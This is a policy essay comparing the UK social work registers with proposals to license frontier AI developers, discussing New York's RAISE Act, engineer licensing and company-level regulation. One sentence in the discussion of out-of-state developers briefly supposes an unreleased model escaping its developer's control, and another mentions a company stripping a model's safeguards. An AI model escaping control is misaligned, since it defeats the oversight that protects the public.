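# Licensing frontier AI developers on the model of the UK social work registers

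## The UK social work registers and the idea of licensing AI developers

In the United Kingdom, a person has to be on a public register to work as a social worker. The work includes assessing people's needs and risks, investigating suspected abuse of children or vulnerable adults, and stepping in to help or protect them, according to the *Social Worker* entry in the UK government's list of regulated professions. Each of the four nations has its own register and regulator: Social Work England, the Scottish Social Services Council, Social Care Wales and the Northern Ireland Social Care Council.

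Since 2023, some politicians, researchers and technology executives have argued that companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should need official permission too. The social work registers are a reasonable test case for that idea because they have run for more than twenty years and combine a legal restriction with entry qualifications, renewal, compulsory learning and a disciplinary process. But they list individual people, more than a hundred thousand in England alone, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI models.

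### What the registers are for

The purpose of registration is to protect the public. The law requires Social Work England, the English regulator, to protect the public's health, safety and wellbeing, maintain public confidence in social workers, and maintain professional standards, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). As well as keeping the register, it approves training courses, sets standards for practice, monitors continuing professional development (the learning required of registered professionals after they qualify), and runs fitness to practise, the process for investigating registered people and, where necessary, restricting, suspending or removing them. These jobs depend on each other. A worried parent would learn very little from the register if nobody had checked the people on it before they joined, or if nobody could remove them.

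The English register listed 106,521 people on 31 March 2026, according to Social Work England's *Demographics and diversity of the social work register*, up from 102,861 two years earlier. The annual report also gives a figure of just over 104,000, which counts the people who renewed during the year. Not everyone on the register is working as a social worker. The regulator does not require registrants to give employment details, so for about 8 per cent of them it has no record of what kind of social work they do, if any.

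The other three registers hold far fewer social workers. The Scottish Government's *Fairer Scotland Duty Impact Assessment* (2026) gives 10,778 for Scotland, Social Care Wales lists 6,943, and the Northern Ireland Social Care Council (2026) counted 6,900. The UK has roughly 131,000 registered social workers in total, about four-fifths of them in England. England's register covers only social workers, but the other three cover a much wider workforce. In Northern Ireland, social workers make up about one in seven of the 49,597 people on the register, and nearly all the rest are social care workers, such as staff in residential homes and home care workers.

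### Three regulators in England

Social workers campaigned for regulation long before they got it. The British Association of Social Workers, the main professional body, approved a scheme of "accreditation" in principle in 1976, according to *Social Work Regulation* (Jones, 2018), a history written for the association. At that point a UK-wide council regulated social work qualifications, but there was no statutory list of the people who held them. The Care Standards Act 2000 protected the title of social worker in England and Wales and set up councils to register those who used it. Scotland and Northern Ireland passed their own Acts in 2001, and both opened their registers on 1 April 2003.

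Scotland and Northern Ireland still have their original regulators. Wales replaced its Care Council with Social Care Wales in 2017, mainly so that the regulator would also be responsible for improving services. England's arrangements have changed much more.

England's first social work regulator, the General Social Care Council, was set up in 2001 and held its first disciplinary hearings in 2006. Long delays developed, and in 2009 an oversight body, the Council for Healthcare Regulatory Excellence, published a critical report on how the council handled complaints. New leaders had begun to improve the council when, in 2010, the incoming coalition government announced without warning that it would abolish it, along with other public bodies. Jones attributes the decision mainly to saving money. In 2012 the work passed to the Health Professions Council, which regulated a range of health professions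 other than doctors and nurses, and which renamed itself the Health and Care Professions Council to reflect the addition. Social workers immediately became by far the largest group it regulated, but its governing board had only one qualified social worker.

That arrangement lasted seven years. In 2016, amid concern about standards in child protection, ministers announced a third regulator, this time for social workers only. The House of Commons education committee could not see why England needed another change. The government first planned to put the new body under the Secretary of State's control, but Parliament rejected that in favour of a public body at arm's length from ministers. The Children and Social Work Act 2017 created Social Work England on those terms. Jones had worked on national policy in the field since 1985, and his publisher wanted the profession to have a larger say, so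 he was not a neutral observer. Still, his complaint that each closure and restart took attention away from upholding standards is hard to dismiss.

The register last passed to a new regulator, Social Work England, on 2 December 2019. The Department for Education's *Independent review of social work professional regulation in England* (2026), by Dame Annie Hudson, found that the register itself transferred without trouble. Records moved across automatically, and social workers carried on working. But Social Work England also inherited the unfinished disciplinary cases, so it opened with a large caseload a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic.

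### The Hudson review

Parliament provided for Hudson's review in the 2017 Act because the regulator had changed so often and people still disagreed about the right model. Section 64 obliges the government to commission a single review, after five years, of how the part of the Act dealing with social work regulation is operating. The reviewer must be independent of both the government and Social Work England. Bridget Phillipson, the Education Secretary, appointed Hudson in 2025, and the review appeared in July 2026. Hudson had once chaired the College of Social Work, a professional body that closed in 2015, but by her own account she knew rather less about the intricacies of regulation when she started.

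Her team visited six local authorities, chosen to vary in location, type and rate of referral to the regulator. They also visited four universities and colleges that train social workers, met National Health Service staff and managers, watched disciplinary hearings in several professions, and reviewed nine recent fitness to practise decisions with legal advice. In all, they spoke to more than 490 people, including social workers who had been investigated and members of the public who had raised concerns.

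An open call for evidence ran alongside this for three weeks in November 2025 and drew 4,079 responses, 3,975 of them through an online form. Of the online respondents, 3,088 were practising social workers or their managers, and 531 were adult members of the public, nearly all with some experience of having a social worker. A member of the review's staff read every response. The team also used two language models to help sort the written answers into themes, and specialists checked the results.

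The 4,079 respondents to the call for evidence were self-selected, and Hudson's review for the Department for Education warns against generalising from them. Most of the performance figures came from central government and the regulator, Social Work England, whose data collection Hudson judged not yet good enough for a body of its kind. The finding that fitness to practise cases are slow is solid, because social workers, the regulator's leaders and the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulator, all agree. Findings that rest on the call for evidence alone are weaker, because they mostly show what concerned the people who responded.

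Hudson found that the register works, that the rules on recording learning need reform, and that the fitness to practise system is not effective. She did not want a fourth regulator, and thought Social Work England should fix its own problems. She also found widespread confusion about the body's purpose. Many social workers wanted it to speak for them, and resented paying a fee to a body that did not. She answered that a regulator protects the public, and that somebody else should speak for the profession. In the Department for Education's *Independent Review of Social Work Professional Regulation in England Government Response* (2026), ministers accepted her central conclusion that regulation needs sustained improvement. Hudson assessed only England's regulator, though she took evidence from the other three UK nations for comparison.

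### Registration, certification and licensing

Current law differs on three points from the usual description of the UK system, part of which the British Association of Social Workers has repeated on its website. In that description, social workers renew their registration every two years after fifteen days of training, and commit a crime if they practise unregistered.

Loose vocabulary does not help. People use "registered", "certified" and "licensed" as if they meant the same thing, and they don't.

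Registration puts a name on an official public list, and the law attaches some right to being listed, often only the right to use a title. In Britain, for example, anyone may draw up plans for a neighbour's extension, but only a person on the architects' register may practise under the name of architect. Certification is a formal statement that a person or company meets a standard, and it does not by itself restrict what anyone may do. A first-aid certificate shows an employer that its holder passed a course, but people without one may still give first aid. A licence, such as a driving licence, is stricter because a person must obtain it before the activity is lawful, and an authority can refuse it or take it away.

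Registration and licensing can overlap in practice, since a legislature can make registration a condition of doing the work, which makes the register a licence in effect. Official descriptions also blur the distinction. The UK government entry on social workers lists the profession under "reserved activities", which normally means work that only registered or licensed people may do, but the text beneath that label is mostly about a protected title, which is a name that only registered people may use. If the law protects only the title, an unqualified person can do much the same work under another name. This difference would matter greatly for AI, because a company that lost only the right to call itself a frontier developer could carry on as before.

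### Frontier developers and the debate of 2023

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one. Laws usually identify these companies by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws also consider revenue.

The idea of licensing AI developers reached a wide public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He suggested a new government agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a company that broke safety rules. That September the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for AI legislation that called for a licensing regime for advanced models.

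A few months later, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, set out the case for licensing in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. He began with the severity of the possible harm. Most legal remedies, such as suing a company for damages, apply only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the harm could be very great. A licence lets the state set conditions beforehand. Smith added that some of the danger arises before a model is released. For example, a rival state might steal a powerful system from the poorly secured data centre where it was trained. A rule that applied only at release would not cover this, so Smith wanted requirements on the computing hardware and the training as well.

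Smith warned that a badly drafted regime might leave loopholes or give the job to an agency without the skill to do it. A very burdensome one might entrench the few companies able to afford compliance, or needlessly slow useful progress. He pointed out that machine learning expertise was in industry and academia and was scarce in the federal government. An AI regulator might therefore have to learn partly from the companies it was meant to judge, whereas Social Work England can draw on a large profession, spread across hundreds of employers and universities, for its idea of competent practice. Writing in January 2024, Smith also thought that speed might be such a regulator's most important quality because the technology was moving so fast.

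The proposal is also ambiguous. Smith described licensing as a system in which frontier developers would "register with a government body", which would then require them to follow certain practices during training and release. Taken literally, this is a register with conditions. It becomes a licence only if the body can refuse a developer or stop one that is already operating.

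## What the law forbids without registration

England's rules on unregistered practice are regulations 28 to 33 of *The Social Workers Regulations 2018*, which fill little more than a page. Regulation 28 bans anyone who is not registered from practising as a social worker in England or using the title of social worker. Unregistered practice is not a crime, though many people believe it is, probably because they read only regulation 28. People on the Welsh, Scottish or Northern Irish registers are exempt from the bans while they practise in England temporarily. Social Work England decides what counts as temporary from how often, how regularly and for how long they work there, according to Community Care, a news site for the profession. Regulation 29 prohibits false claims to be registered or to hold a social work qualification, whether people make them about themselves or about someone else.

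Breaking a ban of this kind is a crime only if the legislation also makes it an offence, and the offences in regulations 30 to 32 are narrower than the bans. Getting onto the register by fraud, or trying to, is an offence. Using the title, or falsely claiming registration or a qualification, is an offence only if done "with intent to deceive". Withholding evidence or documents from the regulator in certain proceedings is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Regulation 33 makes all of these offences punishable by a fine but not by imprisonment.

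A person who does a social worker's job without registration, and never uses the title or claims to be registered, breaks regulation 28(1) but commits no offence under regulations 30 to 32. Ignoring a formal demand for documents in a disciplinary case, by contrast, is an offence under those regulations. Colum Conway, Social Work England's chief executive, was right to tell Community Care that practising without joining the register "is illegal", but it is not in itself a crime.

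The gap is smaller in practice, because most people who work as social workers also call themselves social workers in emails and reports. A prosecutor could then charge an unregistered person with a title offence, but would still have to prove intent to deceive. A social worker who forgot to renew and kept using the title in emails has broken both bans in regulation 28, but probably did not intend to deceive anyone.

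### Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland

The other three nations also base their offences on deception. In Wales, an unregistered person who intends to deceive commits an offence by using the title "social worker", using a description that implies registration, or pretending in any other way to be a social worker. Social Care Wales' *Protection of Title Policy* (2026) gives the example of a business card with the title on it. "Retired social worker" is acceptable because it makes clear that the person is no longer registered. The penalty is again a fine.

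The *Health and Personal Social Services Act (Northern Ireland) 2001*, as originally passed, defines the offence in nearly the same words and sets a fine of up to level 5, the top of the standard scale. The *Regulation of Care (Scotland) Act 2001* protects the title in Scotland, where the offence also requires intent to deceive.

Northern Ireland's Act also lets the responsible department make regulations that bar unregistered people from particular jobs, and make it an offence to break those regulations. Such a rule depends on the post a person holds, so changing the job title would not get round it. This is much closer to a reserved activity than anything in the English offences.

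### Similar work under another title

Regulation 28(1) could have had much the same effect in England if the regulations around it defined practising as a social worker, but they do not. The ban could be read narrowly, as covering people in posts that employers describe as social work posts, or broadly, as covering anyone who does what social workers do, including many nurses, care coordinators and family support workers. Social Work England's *Misuse of title guidance* (2025) extends the ban to anyone "in a role that requires registration", a phrase that does not appear in the regulation. This helps when a job advertisement lists registration as a requirement, but it largely leaves employers to decide which roles need it.

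Several readers complained about this beneath Community Care's article. One pointed out that the law reserves certain work for solicitors, such as conducting litigation, while unqualified council staff can assess a person's needs and write the care and support plan. Another asked whether the ban applied to councils that send unqualified staff to do statutory work with children in need. Anonymous comments can't establish how common any of this is, but the weakness in the law is real. Although other legislation reserves a few tasks for social workers, including certain adoption reports, an employer can give much of the remaining work to someone with another job title.

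There is a reasonable case for protecting only the title, which may be about as much as the law can sensibly do for a profession like social work. The work overlaps with nursing, teaching, youth work and ordinary family care, so a definition broad enough to catch every evasion would also catch charity volunteers who ask a homeless person what help he needs. Most employers of social workers are public bodies, which have their own reasons to hire registered staff, and the protected title lets them and the public quickly tell who is qualified.

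### How regulators enforce the title

Social Work England opened 105 misuse-of-title cases in 2021-22 and 164 in 2022-23, according to a board paper reported by Community Care. It opened another 66 between April and September 2023, up from 42 in the same months of 2022. Conway described the increase as more people practising without registration, and the regulator added staff and new guidance to deal with it.

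The monthly figures suggest that much of the rise came from social workers who had accidentally let their registration lapse. Cases peaked at 37 in December 2022, followed by 30 in January and 26 in February, so more than half of the year's total arrived in the three months after the renewal period closed. Just over 1,000 people appeared to have dropped off the register by accident that winter, and more than 800 of them applied to rejoin. The regulator said that some cases came from social workers who had failed to renew, and others from members of the public who could not find someone's name on the register. It did not report how the cases ended, so the figures don't show how many involved an impostor.

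The regulator's staff usually check the register, contact the person, explain the law and tell them to stop. They may send a cease-and-desist letter, and may go to the police if the person ignores them or carries on. Social Care Wales starts with a warning letter and a note to the employer, even when it is satisfied that the person meant to deceive, and treats prosecution as a last resort.

When a case reaches court, the penalty can be small. An unqualified assistant at a fostering agency was the first person convicted of posing as a qualified social worker under the Care Standards Act 2000. She had called herself a senior supervising social worker in references for former colleagues. She pleaded guilty and paid a total of £230, according to Children & Young People Now's *Careers GSCC update*. Her offences ran from November 2009 to August 2010, so the first conviction came about a decade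 after Parliament passed the Act.

For a social worker whose registration has lapsed, the administrative consequences are probably worse than the fine. Social Work England tells them to stop practising at once, inform their employer and report themselves. Both they and the employer must then account for the period in writing, including which tasks the person did and the risk this posed to the public. The regulator puts any application to return on hold while it decides whether to prosecute and whether the episode should keep the person off the register. It gives no timescale for these decisions. Months without a social worker's salary would cost far more than £230. The register is effective because people need to be on it to earn a living and employers can look them up.

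### What an AI law would have to define

Protecting a title would achieve little with AI developers, because their customers pay for what a model can do. An AI law therefore has to restrict an activity instead, and English social work law avoided defining one. The AI law has to state which models and companies it covers, and whether it applies to training a model, releasing it or running it.

Training compute is the usual legal test. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of parameters in a model (the numerical values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

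Compute is a useful legal threshold because developers have to plan and pay for it in advance, so they can calculate it before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Under the Act's *Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2026), a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. A frontier model must also be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so the law would not cover a specialised weather model however much compute it took.

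Compute is still only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2027 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2029, half the threshold, and its developer could build an equally dangerous system outside the Act. As chips get cheaper, more developers of fairly ordinary models may also exceed a threshold meant for a handful of leading developers. The threshold is set in the statute, so raising or lowering it would take another Act.

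Distillation makes the first problem worse. It uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one that can do similar things at much lower cost. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the version of the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered distilled models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. The final definitions do not mention distillation, so a distilled model now counts only if it passes the same threshold of 10^26 operations as any other model.

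Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The Act adds the computing used for later changes to that of the original training run. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company is a frontier developer. This rule is sensible when one company does all the training, but it is unclear how it applies when a second company modifies the model. If one company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and another downloads it and uses 10^23 to change it, perhaps to remove the safeguards, the altered model is over the threshold. Whether the second company is a frontier developer depends on whether "has used" means its own computing or the running total, and the definitions can support either reading. If only its own computing counts, a company can release a modified frontier model without being covered.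 If the running total counts, a small firm that adapts such a model for customer service becomes a frontier developer.

Developers can also move out of state. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, while California's equivalent law has no express limit of this kind. If a company trained a model in Texas or abroad, the Act would not apply until the company offered it to customers in New York or ran it there. A model that stayed inside the company might never be covered, although it could still be stolen or escape its developer's control. Social work is easier to regulate by location because much of it happens where the client lives. England also relies on the Welsh register's own checks when it admits a social worker from Cardiff, whereas New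 York has no equivalent register elsewhere to rely on.

Most of the heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This spares small firms, but it would also spare a start-up that raised several billion dollars and trained a very powerful model before selling anything. An earlier version of the Act avoided this by using a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing instead.

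### New York's register of large developers

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), is the part of the RAISE Act closest to a professional register. It opens like a licensing law, by barring large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The ban covers everything from training to everyday use, which makes it far broader than a rule about who may use a professional title.

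The developer has to file only a modest statement, which gives its name, any other names it trades under, the addresses of its headquarters and each New York office, and three contacts, one of whom must answer official inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 per cent or more, so one without such an owner would list no owners. The company must renew the statement periodically and whenever the information changes materially.

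Developers file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January to register. It had made its first full-time hire only that September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

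Section 1428 creates a minimal register and does not allow DIGIT to turn a developer down. The company does not have to show that its staff are competent, that its security is adequate or that its models are safe, and the section contains no procedure for striking a company off. DIGIT may ask for more information in the statement, as the law firm Davis Polk noted, so it could in principle require details about safety, but it could not refuse a developer for giving a bad answer.

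The rest of the Act deals with safety mostly by making companies keep their own promises. *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the company sets danger thresholds, but the company chooses the thresholds. The bill that passed in 2025 was stricter. It included a ban, absent from the final Act, on a large developer deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The ban would have set a legal standard of safety that the company had not written, but it would not have been a licence, because the developer would have made the first judgement and the state could only have challenged it afterwards.

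England checks social workers before registering them, but its criminal penalties apply mainly to people who lie about being registered. New York bars large AI developers from the regulated activity until they file, and it lets any of them file. A licence for frontier AI would need England's check on entry, New York's restriction on the activity, and a penalty large enough to matter to the companies.

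### What the penalty would cost

A developer that operates without a current statement faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes towards the regulator's costs. DIGIT can impose this after giving notice and holding a hearing. The same daily penalty applies to a company that fails to correct false information.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is useful for judging the size of the penalty because its accounts are public. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At $1,000 a day, a company that stayed unregistered for all 92 days of that quarter would owe $92,000, which Anthropic took in roughly every 43 seconds. The daily rate would have to be about $1.85 million for the penalty to reach even 1 per cent of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. There is no sign that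 Anthropic or any other large developer plans to ignore the requirement, and filing is so easy that refusing would make little sense. But if the state ever attached a demanding condition to the filing, a company that objected could pay the $1,000 a day and carry on.

Other penalties might also apply. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law, 2026), the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The section covers failing to publish or transmit a required document, failing to report an incident, making certain false statements and breaking the company's own safety framework. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), also a law firm's summary, counts a missing disclosure statement among the required documents. Davis Polk mentions only the daily penalty for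 a missing statement. Wiley Rein's reading fits the words of the statute, but no court has had the chance to rule on it. Anthropic takes in $3 million of revenue about every 23 minutes. Before the 2026 amendments, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

The drafting may also cause difficulties. The penalty clause in section 1428 refers to a person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", but the Act doesn't define that term, although it defines large frontier developers and frontier models. The sensible interpretation is a frontier model belonging to a large developer, but a company could dispute this.

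### Criminal or civil liability

New York's penalties for failing to register are civil and England's offences are criminal, but the social work evidence suggests that criminal offences are not necessarily stronger. Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and the title offences also require proof of what the person intended. This rightly protects the hundreds of social workers who miss a renewal deadline, but it also means that a regulator will usually prefer to send a letter. New York's section 1428 does not require intent, and DIGIT can impose the daily penalty without waiting for the police or a criminal court.

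Intent would be especially hard to prove against a large company. Dozens of people may take part in planning a training run, and the company's lawyers may sincerely believe that it will stay below the threshold. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody knew it would not. Large companies also deserve less leniency than social workers, because a business with more than $500 million in revenue can afford staff to track filing dates. A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model without realising that it has become a frontier developer is a harder case, and a warning letter would be the right response.

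Criminal law can make an individual fear conviction, which a civil penalty cannot. A company treats a fine as a cost, whether criminal or civil, and it cannot go to prison. Criminal liability would therefore add most if it reached particular executives, which depends on who holds the licence. England makes it a crime to obtain registration by fraud or to withhold evidence from the regulator. Both offences would transfer easily to AI, where a regulator would rely heavily on what companies told it. But for failure to register alone, a civil penalty in proportion to revenue or to the cost of the training run would probably deter more than a criminal fine of the English kind.

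If the danger is serious, a financial penalty may be the wrong remedy, because the public needs the activity to stop. The Act's section on violations provides for penalties but not for orders to stop the activity. Under a general New York statute, Executive Law section 63(12), the attorney general can ask a court to stop persistent illegality by a business, and might try that against a developer that refused to register. An earlier version of the RAISE bill would have allowed such orders directly.

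Two New York legislators, Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright, proposed a much tougher law at the end of October 2026. Their bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would let the attorney general seek court orders to halt dangerous activity, including a model's deployment in New York, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). DIGIT could limit the computing that a developer uses for training and automated research where necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Independent examiners, licensed by the state, would assess each company's safety practices. The bill would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, including rich start-ups with nothing yet to sell. These powers would give the state a way to stop a developer, which section 1428 lacks. But only the examiners would need a licence, and none of the powers StateScoop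 described would require a developer to get approval before it starts training.

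## Whether to license engineers, companies or models

The English register lists people, and New York's lists companies. A licensing law for frontier AI could require engineers to get permission to work on AI, as social workers must to practise, or require companies to get permission to operate, as banks must. It could also require developers to get approval for each model, as drug companies must for each new medicine. Social work has no equivalent to approving each model, since social workers don't have to submit an assessment of a family to the regulator before using it.

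### Sharma's case for licensing engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, made the fullest case for licensing engineers in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She blames much harmful AI on engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. Her opening example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools within months to diagnose patients and predict the spread of the disease. One developer built, tested and deployed its tool in four weeks. By her account, researchers who later examined these tools found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them, and concluded that none was ready for real patients, although some hospitals were already using them.

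Sharma would require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. Applicants would have to study at an accredited university, with compulsory courses including safety, security and ethics, and then show that they were competent. A federal board would set the qualifications, issue the licences and decide what counts as AI engineering. The profession would write detailed technical and ethical standards, and a tribunal could fine, suspend or strike off an engineer who broke them. To stop engineers from protecting each other, she suggests giving the board equal numbers of practising and non-practising members, and perhaps handing enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

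People harmed by a system could also sue its engineers for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. The jury would have to defer to experts on what competent members of the profession do, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it may decide that a whole industry's usual practice is careless. An engineer who followed accepted practice, or a minority view with responsible support, would therefore be fairly safe. One who followed neither could not use a contract clause to escape liability to outsiders. Sharma says courts will not apply this standard to an occupation without a formal licensing system. She expects employers to insure their engineers, as hospitals insure doctors, which would give managers a financial reason not to push them into careless work.

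The most attractive part of the proposal is that a licensed engineer could refuse an employer's orders. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if their care would suffer, because the doctor would be committing malpractice. Sharma argues that, in the same way, Meta could not make its engineers publish the most capable models if the profession had prohibited this as against the public interest.

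A doctor's refusal is effective because the same standard binds any other doctor the hospital asks. AI engineers have few such standards. Suppose a manager cuts the safety testing of a new model from six weeks to two. An engineer can cite her licence only if the profession has agreed how long such tests should last or what they must establish. Sharma concedes that existing AI standards are "threadbare" beside medical ones. Her example of a good standard is the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts took six years to produce.

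Malpractice law could also be weakest for the most powerful models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of US companies at the frontier at five to ten. If they all shortened their tests under competitive pressure, short tests would become the custom, and an engineer who ran them would have a defence. Written standards could prevent this, but most of the people qualified to write them work for those companies.

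Sharma's proposed exemptions for academic research and open-source work cause another difficulty. She justifies them on the grounds that a doctor studying a treatment in a laboratory isn't practising medicine. This is sensible for a graduate student, but a frontier training run is also research until the company decides to sell the result. Somebody could steal the model before then, which was one of Smith's reasons for wanting rules on training.

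Licensing also helps most in a field with many incompetent people. Sharma reports that perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-1800s could not write. Frontier AI companies recruit some of the most qualified people in computing, and an entrance exam would probably turn away very few of them. The companies' difficulty is that even very able people can't fully predict what a new model will do. Sharma's proposal looks stronger for the hospital suppliers in her opening example, who made elementary mistakes on products with a definite purpose.

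### One professional and one client

Professional registers rely on a regulator being able to connect a piece of work to a person. A social worker has named clients. If she records a visit to a child that she never made, the case file and the family can show it, and a panel can ask her why. A fair panel will take it into account if her employer gave her far too many cases, but it can still identify the decision, the person who made it and somebody to whom she owed a duty.

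A frontier model has no single author. One team selects the training data, others train the model, test it and build the safeguards, and executives decide when to release it. A criminal might then use the model to break into a hospital's computers. The data team might have included examples of malicious code because the model needed them to learn defence. The testers might have reported some risk after the two weeks they had, and the executives might have judged it acceptable. Each of them may have done competent work by the standards of the job, and striking off any one of them would look arbitrary.

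In *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, a review of nine policy options, Hadley (2022) observed that AI developers have no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first, and that many work for companies whose duty is to shareholders. She added that investigators can rarely trace an AI incident to a single person or action.

Sharma takes a good answer to the problem of large teams from structural engineering. In 1981 a walkway in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, and argued afterwards that each engineer was responsible for his own part of the work. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that the engineer whose seal is on the final design is responsible for the whole structure. Sharma would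 apply the same rule to AI, so that whoever gave final approval to a product would be responsible for everything from the choice of data to the adversarial testing.

Requiring a licensed engineer to seal each model would at least identify a responsible person. But she would have only a sample of the model's behaviour to rely on, whereas for a walkway she could have someone calculate the load on each joint. She would also need the power to say no. Senior executives make the final decision in a frontier company, and they may not be engineers, so the law would have to license them or give a licensed engineer a veto over them. Otherwise the company could pay somebody to sign and take the blame.

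A reader of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog suggested licensing the users of AI rather than its developers. He pointed out that the Hippocratic Oath was not meant for corporate employees. Doctors are personally responsible for prescribing a drug that a company makes, and licensed professionals could likewise be responsible for using AI on a client's behalf. This would restore the one-to-one relationship between professional and client, and existing registers could handle much of the licensing. A social worker who signed a bad assessment written by a chatbot would still be responsible for it. However, this approach would not control who builds the models.

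### Earlier attempts to license software engineers

The United States has already tried licensing software engineers. Texas became the first state to do so in 1998, according to Hadley. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, opposed the idea as premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. A national licensing exam followed in 2013. The examiners dropped it in April 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings.

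Hadley rated the licensing or certification of AI developers as having high barriers to adoption, a low chance of voluntary use and medium potential impact. She rated potential impact as high only for audits and assessments before a system goes into use, and for accountability afterwards. These ratings are her own judgements from the literature. She still thought professional societies should prioritise a narrow scheme of this kind, and that it would probably need a mandate for particular roles, products or industries.

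The 81 candidates are weaker evidence against Sharma than they first appear. Texas had generous exemptions and enforced its rule lightly, and few other states showed any interest, so most programmers could ignore the exam without losing work. A compulsory licence would certainly have attracted more people. But the episode does show that programmers did not want the qualification for its own sake, which weakens Sharma's case because she expects professional status to change the culture as well as the rules. Hadley's review includes another finding that counts against that hope. McNamara and colleagues had students and working professionals read the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics before deciding what to do in 11 software dilemmas, and reading it made no difference to their answers. Sharma could fairly reply that nobody in the experiment stood to lose a licence.

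In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), a short post about Sharma's article written before the article's final publication, Schneier wrote that he could see the appeal of licensing but that it had "never seemed feasible", and he was not sure it was feasible now. He gave no reasons, but his readers gave several. The most serious was that anyone can download a model made abroad by people no American board has licensed.

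British proposals have been more modest. BCS (formerly the British Computer Society), the professional body for computing, has asked for registration several times. Its then chief executive, Rashik Parmar, compared this to medicine, telling Tech Monitor, "We have a register of doctors who can be struck off". According to UKAuthority, the report he was promoting called for clear whistleblowing routes and for every technologist in a high-stakes AI role to register. ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors* reported that BCS extended the demand before the 2024 general election to senior technology leaders, including those who run companies in critical national infrastructure. Including leaders was an improvement, since they make the decisions that engineers would otherwise have to resist.

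In *Trustworthy Technology* (2025), BCS proposed requiring registration for every public sector technology job, including contractors' jobs. It also proposed a public register for high-impact roles, whose members would work towards published goals for continuing professional development. BCS commissioned a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 UK adults, in which 82 per cent agreed that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and meet independent standards. Only half thought an independent body such as BCS should be responsible for upholding those standards. BCS has an interest in the outcome, because it promotes its own professional registration and would probably gain members from a compulsory scheme. The public sector rule would cover a contractor who installs a benefits system for a council, but probably not the people in San Francisco who trained the model it uses.

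### Licensing the company

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI law should apply to large developers as organisations and give less weight to the properties of particular models. They call this entity-based regulation and compare it mainly with financial regulation. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail, whereas a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next. A frontier developer resembles the bank because it keeps running, monitoring and changing its models after release.

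Examining a model would never reveal some of the dangers. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a hostile state steals it. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to catch saboteurs. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart. One could be a very capable autonomous agent with no special knowledge of biological weapons, while a weaker model in the same company has been trained on that subject. A regulator who looked at each model alone could miss the risk.

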